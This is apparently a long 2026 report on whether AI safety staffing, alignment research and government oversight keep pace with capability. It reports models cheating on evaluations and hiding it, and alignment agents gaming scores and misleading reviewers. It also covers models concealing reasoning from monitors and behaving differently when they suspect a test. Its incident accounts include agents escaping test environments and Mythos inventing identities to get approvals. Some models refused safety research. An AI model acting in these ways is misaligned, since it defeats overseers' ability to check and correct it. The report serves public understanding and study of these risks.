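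OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach of trust was or whether it told the three researchers. They have not proved that OpenAI dismissed them for their views. The main evidence for their suspicion is that OpenAI dismissed three prominent safety advocates at once, gave at least one of them only a vague reason, and was negotiating access at the time for the kind of outside evaluator that two of them had worked with. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, wrote that most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers. He accepted that OpenAI might have had good reasons that it could not easily publish because of legal, ethical and practical constraints.

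There is also some evidence against their suspicion. OpenAI had tolerated the same people's public criticism for months. In July, 394 of its employees had signed the letter asking for tools to slow AI development, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Wang, who had introduced the word "pacing" for that idea, guessed that the signatories at all companies, by then nearly 1,400, made up 8–10% of frontier company staff. A company that wanted to punish people for that opinion could have picked from hundreds of employees. On the other hand, the letter asked the government to prepare for a later slowdown, which required nothing of companies now, whereas contact with METR had led to a detailed public report on OpenAI's worst known failure.

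The dismissals may discourage other staff whatever the true reason, because the remaining staff know roughly as much about them as the public does. Wang wrote that employees would conclude they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. The letter therefore asked OpenAI to specify how staff may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect honest employees even if the company was right about these three. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

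### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI at about the same time, and neither he nor the company described any breach of rules. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches, so he knew in detail how the company judged a model before release.

Robinson gave his reasons for quitting in an essay for The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but that its failures were becoming more serious as its models became more capable, and he pointed to models that had gone out of control in testing. Business Standard's *OpenAI safety employee quits, urges nuclear-level safeguards for AI risks* (2026) quotes his view that his former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the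 next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection and slow, careful planning, so that one mistake would not cause a disaster.

Robinson's most specific complaint was about hiring. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience keeping aircraft, nuclear reactors or the financial system safe. OpenAI could easily answer this by naming such people, if it has any. According to Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson was less worried about human extinction than many who had resigned before him, which makes him harder to dismiss as someone who had arrived with fixed beliefs about AI. Achiam, who is still at OpenAI, publicly called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices adequate for the models of 2025 could no longer prevent serious incidents.

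OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Its training pauses in August support the claim about slowing down, but they came after the attack on Hugging Face. Robinson's objection was that the company learns from accidents when it should be preventing them.

Robinson told Ezra Klein of The New York Times that alignment was a scientific problem nobody knew how to solve, and that the cause was not a lack of resources or effort. If he is right, keeping the 20% promise in full might not have been enough, though researchers who lack computing power are also less likely to find out.

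### Numbers of staff

Reliable figures on safety staff are hard to find, partly because companies define the work differently. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2024 that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16 in a few months. Fortune (2024) reported his view that people focused on that problem were "increasingly marginalized". OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023 and about 1,700 by October 2024, so if he was right, the share working on AGI safety fell from about 4% to about 1%. He had left OpenAI that spring and relied partly on what he heard, and his count excluded people working on the safety of current products. Some former Superalignment staff may also have continued similar research under another title.

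The best recent evidence in the other direction is Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people to safety and security work in November 2026. Mathur reported that they included some of the company's senior technical leaders. Stephen McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide were working full time on technical AI safety. Anthropic moved about a sixth as many people, although many of them will work on security, which is a broader field than the one he counted.

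Moving senior people into safety work is better evidence of commitment than a new team with a new name, but they may not stay. Anthropic will want many of the same skills when pretraining starts in January, and a chief executive who can move 100 people with one decision can also reverse that decision. The number still working on alignment and security in mid-2027 would be more informative than the number who moved in November.

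### Computing power

Public figures on computing power are scarcer than those on staff. Most are leaks, like the 1–2% for Superalignment, or guesses, like Shlegeris's 3% and Shah's 0.3% for a hypothetical safety team at a careless company. All are weak evidence of what safety teams receive now.

One exception is the extra 20% or so that OpenAI spends on monitoring its models as they run. This is a percentage of a smaller total than in the 2023 promise, so the two are not directly comparable. But it shows that OpenAI will spend heavily on safety when its own agents have just attacked other companies and it wants to resume training. Research on controlling future models has to compete for computing power without such an emergency, and managers can refuse it for another quarter without visible harm.

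## Whether alignment research keeps pace with capability

Extra staff and computing power help an alignment group only if its research works. The group has to find and remove faults in each new model, which is usually more capable than the last. Most of this work culminates in an assessment before release. In September 2026, one such assessment led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

### How a pre-release assessment works

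Suppose a company is about to release a model that will write and run code on customers' computers. Its alignment group wants to know whether the model deceives people or acts without permission.

The group starts by watching the model in invented situations. A common test for deception asks a factual question plainly, to find out what the model treats as true, then asks it again in a situation that rewards a false answer. A test for exceeding permission gives the model a task with stated limits and a tempting way around them. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated. When asked afterwards, the models admitted what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

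Tests like these can reveal faults but cannot prove that a model has none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. If a model had passed all 475 runs, the result would show with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below about 0.6%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A 0.6% failure rate would mean about 6,000 failures in a million tasks.

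That calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use, but models often write that they suspect they are being tested. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of six models. Depending on the model, this suspicion appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one evaluation, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the sessions analysed from real use of Codex, the company's coding agent. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, though the suspicion alone does not prove that it did. The tests may also miss how a company uses its own model. *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Alan Chan, of the think tank GovAI, told reporters that published evaluations may not have been representative of where the models were running.

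The group also reads the reasoning that the model writes while it works. This can reveal a purpose that the actions alone do not, such as deleting a file to hide an error. But this record is incomplete. In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, Exame reports. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without the model mentioning it, so some of those explanations were more faithful than the percentages suggest.

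Researchers can also examine the numbers a model computes between reading a request and writing an answer. One method is to collect many cases in which the model lied and many in which it did not, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to use these numbers to tell them apart. A probe may catch a lie that both the answer and the reasoning conceal. But it may miss kinds of lie that were not among its examples, and it may have learned to detect something that merely accompanies lying, such as a topic or a style. A probe that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that the model is honest.

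Finally, the group trains the model against the faults it has found and tests it again. A lower failure rate may mean that the training fixed the faults, or only that the model learned to do well on those particular tests. Researchers therefore hold back some tests until the end. They must also be careful about training on the model's written reasoning, because the model may learn to leave out the incriminating words and keep the behaviour.

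### Progress on faults that researchers can score

Much alignment research is a slow cycle of proposing a fix, training the model and testing it again. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents carry out this cycle for ten failures, each studied in a small model that anyone can download.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model |
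|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps to gain an unneeded advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Says something that contradicts what it knows, under pressure | Gemma-2-2B |
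| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

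For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and the other agents' results, chose a method, and described it in writing before seeing its results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions or copying a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the model.

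The score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the training closed. If the untrained model scores 60% on a test and the trained one 80%, the training has closed (80 − 60)/(100 − 60), or half the gap. The researchers combined the results of three to five tests for each failure using a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives a score of 30%, where an ordinary average would give 50%. If any test shows no improvement, the score is zero. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

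The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained model on tests the agents had never seen, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In longer automated audits, which try to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, the trained models did better in almost every case.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field each spent up to eight hours devising methods. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

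Chen and colleagues do not treat the human and agent results as directly comparable, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. An experienced researcher with the same 48 hours and chips might have done much better. The agents are much cheaper, at about $4 an hour compared with the $150 an hour the human researchers earned.

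Companies will need today's models to help align stronger ones, and a further experiment came closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 had to fix the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. It dealt with all ten together because repairing one failure can worsen another. After about 60 hours the early version scored 65% on an automated audit, against 72% for the released model. The training used only about 2,400 examples. The audit covered only those ten failures, so it does not show that Sonnet 5 could replace the rest of Anthropic's alignment work.

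The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, but in a few they tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the methods reported in the paper came from a confirmed cheating attempt. According to the paper, the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

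This is progress on well-understood faults, but it depended on short experiments with good tests. If a failure appeared only in work lasting two days, researchers would get only one attempt in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

### Research that nobody can score

Much of alignment research has no test to optimise. Someone has to decide which proposals deserve months of work before any results exist, often with future systems in mind. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested in *TASTE* whether AI models can make these choices the way experienced safety researchers do.

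Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored the proposals in each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Keeping only judgements made with strong confidence, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, left 92 pairs. Another researcher would pick the preferred proposal an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked it 60% of the time.

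With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% on 95% of attempts, so the best model is barely distinguishable from guesswork. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, scored near chance.

The benchmark keeps the cases where researchers were most likely to agree, which inflates the human figure. Their estimated agreement before they discussed the proposals was only 53%. The benchmark also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong, and does not record which proposals would have worked. One reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to give a considered opinion.

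METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models show similar weaknesses outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four areas of AI research with what human researchers went on to publish, and the AI agents fell well short, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. Poor judgement therefore slows capability research too, but capability researchers can more often test an idea by running an experiment and scoring the result.

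### Models that are harder to monitor

Alignment groups also need to see what a model is doing. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* examined how well people could continue to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The institute expected this ability to decline unless developers acted to protect it.

By December, results were available from tests of unreleased models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent were weakening, some faster than they had expected. More generally, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning shows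 when asked to. In simulations, recent models more often went undetected by a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI says that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

In *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*, Shivam described an OpenAI-led study from March 2026 in which researchers asked 13 models to change how their reasoning read, for instance by avoiding certain words. The models' success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%.

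Better pretraining may be part of the cause. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in November that models' ability to reason without writing out their reasoning closely follows improvements in pretraining. If that continues, companies will unintentionally weaken one of their main safety tools by making models more capable. They could choose to preserve visible reasoning, as the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had urged.

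More written reasoning does not always help the monitor. In one AISI simulation that Exame reports, GPT-6.2 Astra failed to flag 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. When it also had access to the full reasoning, it missed 51%. OpenAI did not explain the result or say how many records it covered. In other experiments, access to the reasoning sometimes caught problems that the actions did not reveal, so it needs testing with each new pair of monitor and monitored model.

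### Safetywashing

Companies also publish safety scores, and a rising score can give a false impression that alignment research is keeping up. Richard Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how many of these scores were really measures of general capability. They worked in three steps:

1. They collected many models' results on ordinary capability tests, such as tests of knowledge and reasoning.
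2. They combined these into one capability score per model, using principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted average which best captures the differences between models.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

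Scores on many safety tests, including a well-known test of truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability and with the computing power used in training. A larger model knows more facts, so it avoids more common misconceptions and scores higher on truthfulness even without any safety research. Scores on tests of social bias and resistance to jailbreaks correlated much more weakly with capability. More capable models tended to do worse on tests of hazardous knowledge because they knew more that could be misused.

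A company that reported the truthfulness result as a safety achievement would be safetywashing, even if it didn't mean to mislead. The model would give fewer false answers, which is good for its users. But that improvement would have come anyway, and it doesn't show whether the model tells the truth when it has a reason not to. Ren and his colleagues recommended that safety researchers focus on goals they can separate from general capability.

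Later work supports that distinction. In 2025 Ren and others published MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Help Net Security reports that AISI's cheating tests found no connection between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and that the institute attributed the differences more to training and alignment. The tests covered only five models, so that finding could easily change. The study by Chen and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing each model with itself before and after training.

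A general claim that a model is well aligned is harder to assess. In early September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the new model the company's most aligned and said a test based on the Hugging Face incident had helped check this. Later that month, AISI's results on Astra's unsanctioned attacks were less favorable, but they came from different tests, so both findings could be accurate. The relevant AISI test was still a better guide to the risk that worried people most that summer.

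### Comparing the two speeds

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the time horizon, the most widely used measure of how fast capability is growing. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, has an AI agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. A simple version of the curve is p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the human time and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, the human time at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours may finish a 27-hour task much sooner, because the horizon measures how long tasks take a human expert.

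Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes, according to Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

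The individual figures are uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, but Lee reports that the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours, because the model could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) revised its set in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. November's estimate is equivalent to about 110 days.

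In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin goes further, arguing that the measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace skilled workers. The tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and METR timed a small and, in his view, biased sample of people. These are good reasons to doubt that an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any job that takes a person 27 hours, but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because most of the same flaws affected the measurements of older models too.

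No comparable number exists for alignment, but *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports some of the inputs. The working weeks staff recorded on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. At METR's rate, the time horizon would have grown more than fourfold over the same eight months. The two figures measure different things, and AI agents also make each safety researcher more productive. OpenAI estimated that agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

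Those agents can help both safety and capability teams. Capability research probably gains more, because more of its results are easy to check and it usually has more computing power. METR's November assessment of Anthropic found that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there, according to Newsroom America. Safety research can keep up on faults like the ten that Chen and colleagues studied, but research that nobody can score shows no sign of a similar acceleration.

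### Alignment for superintelligence

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Jacob Coxon's resignation and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it. He judged the risk from current models to be low, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that month.

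Hubinger's two estimates are consistent. People can still check most of what current models do, and can often correct them when they misbehave. They might be unable to check the work of a system far more capable than themselves, so success with today's models is limited evidence about later ones. The Next Web pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers put the risk far lower. Axios also reported critics' suspicion that the companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations. That would be an odd motive for Hubinger to tell the public that his own team was not clearly on track. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Joe Benton, a co-author of *TASTE* who was still at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

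The closest thing to a plan for keeping pace is to have AI systems do alignment research, as OpenAI's Superalignment team proposed in 2023. Each generation of systems would help people align the next. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, describes three ways this could fail. The AI systems could sabotage the research, they and the people working with them could find no solution, or the research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice.

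Souly, Kirk and colleagues, in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested four earlier frontier models as coding assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two often refused to take part in that research. This is mildly reassuring about those models. Undetected errors are harder to test for, because the people marking the test might make the same mistakes. The *TASTE* results suggest that AI models cannot yet be relied on to catch such errors either. A company that found no solution could hold back its next model, but one with a persuasive and mistaken safety argument would probably release it.

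## What ethics committees and safety institutes in government have achieved

People outside a company may be more likely to catch a mistaken safety argument, because they have no stake in the release. Governments have set up ethics committees, which advise public authorities on their own use of AI, and technical institutes, which test companies' models by agreement. Since 2026 the European Commission and the state of California have also had legal powers over companies that build frontier models.

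### West Midlands Police

West Midlands Police, which covers Birmingham and the area around it, shares an unusually well-documented ethics committee with the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force. Since 2019 the committee has met at least every quarter to advise on tools that analyse data or make predictions. Members see some projects as early ideas and others when they are ready for officers to use, and the commissioner publishes the papers and minutes. Unlike the EU's expert group, which wrote general guidelines, the committee gives an opinion on each tool, though the force does not have to follow its advice.

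Minutes of a July 2020 meeting, published by the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner (2020), list eleven members, including the chair, Marion Oswald, a law academic; Tom Sorell, a philosopher; Peter Fussey, who studies surveillance; and the commissioner's own strategic adviser.

The committee's firmest decision came that month and concerned Most Serious Violence, a tool from a programme funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police. The tool was meant to predict which people known to the police would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. Early versions appeared to be accurate up to 75% of the time. The developers then found a mistake in how they had defined the training data, and accuracy fell below 20% once they corrected it. That spring, the police side replied to the committee that it was reworking the problem and would report back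 (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, 2020). The team asked in July to continue, and the committee unanimously refused. WIRED reported in August that the police had stopped developing the tool in that form and had never used it in operations.

An advisory committee can therefore help to end a project, although here the developers had found the fatal mistake themselves and the committee's contribution was to refuse a second attempt. The force could also accept the refusal fairly easily, because it had no customers waiting and no rival about to release the same thing.

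West Midlands Police disclosed that by December 2025 it was using four predictive models. One divides the area into one-kilometre squares and estimates the likelihood of a knife injury to a young person in each over the next four weeks. A project team uses it to plan patrols. Because this model scores places, it avoids one of the main objections to the rejected tool, that the tool labelled individuals as future offenders. Another model concerns vehicle theft, and its final report went to the committee in February 2023.

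The committee has sometimes struggled to get the attention of senior officers. In July 2019 a chief superintendent and two chief inspectors came to present projects (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, minutes, 2019). By March 2024 the chair was asking whether a senior representative of the force would attend future meetings, and somebody suggested putting the idea to the force (West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner, *Ethics Committee Minutes and Advice 27.03.2024*, 2024).

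A later case shows that the committee can question a senior officer about a policy but has no means of checking whether officers follow it. On 17 September 2025 the committee asked how the force would manage access to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and whether officers would receive training. The JC, a Jewish newspaper, reports that an assistant chief constable replied that the force had already written a policy on permitted uses. A month later the force used Copilot for a report that justified banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa. The report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

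The main study of the committee is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024), which draws on 26 interviews, examines the committee's influence and makes recommendations to national bodies. Oswald chaired the committee and Paterson-Young was a member, so they had unusually good access but also a reason to think well of it. Oswald has also argued that, besides a committee, police forces need clear law and local policy, scientific standards that particular people are responsible for meeting, and accountability at every level. The Copilot case supports her, since the force had a policy and a committee but did not catch the error.

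### New York City's task force

In December 2017 the New York City Council passed a law creating a task force to examine all the city's automated decision systems, programs that help agencies make decisions about matters such as policing or public benefits. The members included academics, technologists and city officials, and they had to recommend how the city should explain these systems to the public and deal with any harm the systems caused.

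The task force never got basic information about the systems that agencies were already using, according to members and observers quoted in Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). A city spokesman did not explain why the city had not supplied a list. The law let agencies withhold anything that would reveal proprietary information or interfere with law enforcement.

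Two members of New York City's task force on automated decision systems complained publicly, seven months before it ended, that it needed to know about actual systems to make useful recommendations (Stoyanovich and Barocas, 2019, *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*). The final report, published in November 2019, had a chapter on the task force's challenges and concluded that there were no quick answers, even about how to define an automated decision system. According to MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps*, the city defended the process against one member's public criticism.

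Meredith Whittaker, a member who had co-founded the AI Now Institute at New York University, told the radio station WNYC that the city had stonewalled the task force. In WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force*, she said the report "could have been written without a task force convened" and showed a clear bias towards the city's use of these systems. In her view, its main proposal was an office with very little authority. The AI Now Institute had prepared its own report, *Confronting Black Boxes* (2019), before the official one appeared. In 2022 the Council passed a law requiring agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, which was a more reliable way to get a list than asking them through a committee.

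The West Midlands committee did better mainly because the police brought it specific projects. It could identify a tool's flaws because it had seen the tool's purpose, data and accuracy. New York's members had the backing of a city law, but they had to write about systems they could not examine.

### How the technical institutes get access

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) depend on AI companies for access to models. Developers give models to AISI, a directorate of the UK's science and technology department, before release under voluntary agreements. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes how staff remove many of the restrictions in the public versions, then set the models difficult tasks such as finding software flaws. The aim is to learn what a model could do if it were misused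 or had more freedom than its developer intended. AISI sends its findings to the developer, but it cannot approve or ban a model.

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in the US Commerce Department. It had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024 and announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. The tests focus on cybersecurity and on biological and chemical weapons. CAISI said in the announcement that it expected "voluntary product improvements" to result, so it cannot block a release either.

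AISI publishes much more of its work than CAISI does. It has reported that recent freely downloadable models lag the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It has also published a study of AI persuasion in the journal *Science*, and in December it warned that models were becoming harder to oversee. Most of CAISI's evaluations of unreleased American models stay private. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable evaluation of China's DeepSeek models, which required no agreement with the developer because anyone can download them.

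Testing dangerous abilities can itself cause harm. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents had acted against real people and systems during one of its hacking tests. The institute had given them internet access because a real attacker would have it. According to Eastern Eye, Anthropic's Mythos model invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, tried to install malicious software, and rewrote files to look harmless. Researchers stopped the exercise after about an hour, and AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had limited internet access, introduced live monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and was ready to resume most of the paused tests.

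### Whether their findings changed a model

The best-documented changes concern the safeguards around models. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that both institutes had tested early versions of its filters for models such as Claude Opus 4. The testers found ways to get past the filters, including one that disguised harmful exchanges. Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. In the same month, OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. Together they could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, but the product was already on sale.

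Without the institutes' findings, the companies might not have made these changes so soon. But both accounts come from the companies, which chose to invite the testers and publicise the results. The changes made the products safer without delaying them. There is no public case of either institute's findings causing a company to postpone or abandon a model.

GPT-6 Astra is an example of the limits. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI tested the model before its release in early September 2026. The institute did not publish its finding on Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations until 28 September. OpenAI may have had this result before the release and gone ahead anyway, or the testing period may have been too short to produce it in time to inform the decision. In both cases, the public learned of the finding after people had started using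 the model.

### New names and less certain access

In February 2025, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, and the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI's main work stayed largely the same, according to the article. The UK institute likewise kept studying how models deceive people and escape control.

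CAISI's independence looks weaker than its technical work. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lost his job as director after four days. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. But Burns had given up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to take the post. No statute establishes CAISI, so an administration could close it or change its purpose without Congress's approval.

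In August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well American models can hack, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). More than a month later it had still not released the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Outsiders could not tell what a company had to do under the framework, or what would follow from a bad result.

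American policy also affected AISI. In September 2026 AISI disclosed that Anthropic had told it no organisation outside the United States had access to the Mythos 5.1 model. Kelly reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The White House had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. In October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list the others. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be clear-eyed about that, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

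Up to May 2026, voluntary access had worked better than law. The EU already had an AI Act by then, but its officials had not been able to try Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that AISI was the only government body in Europe to have tested the model directly. AISI got early access because of its technical staff and good relations with the companies, but it had no legal right to access when a company or another government decided to keep it out.

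### The European Commission's powers

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The providers' duties had begun a year earlier. Companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, assess and reduce the most serious risks from those models, and report serious incidents.

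The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can take the following steps:

1. It can demand documents and information. A company can be liable to a fine for an incomplete or misleading answer.
2. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model itself and require the company to give it access.
3. The Commission can require the company to comply with the Act or reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have it withdrawn.
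4. It can fine the company.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The Commission has so far taken only the first step. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August. Some asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

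The Commission asked further questions about the agents that had escaped from test environments, including how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents took place in Europe. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The effectiveness of a duty to report therefore depends on the company's own monitoring, and OpenAI's had gaps before the attack on Hugging Face.

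The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg adds that the investigations could worsen relations with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

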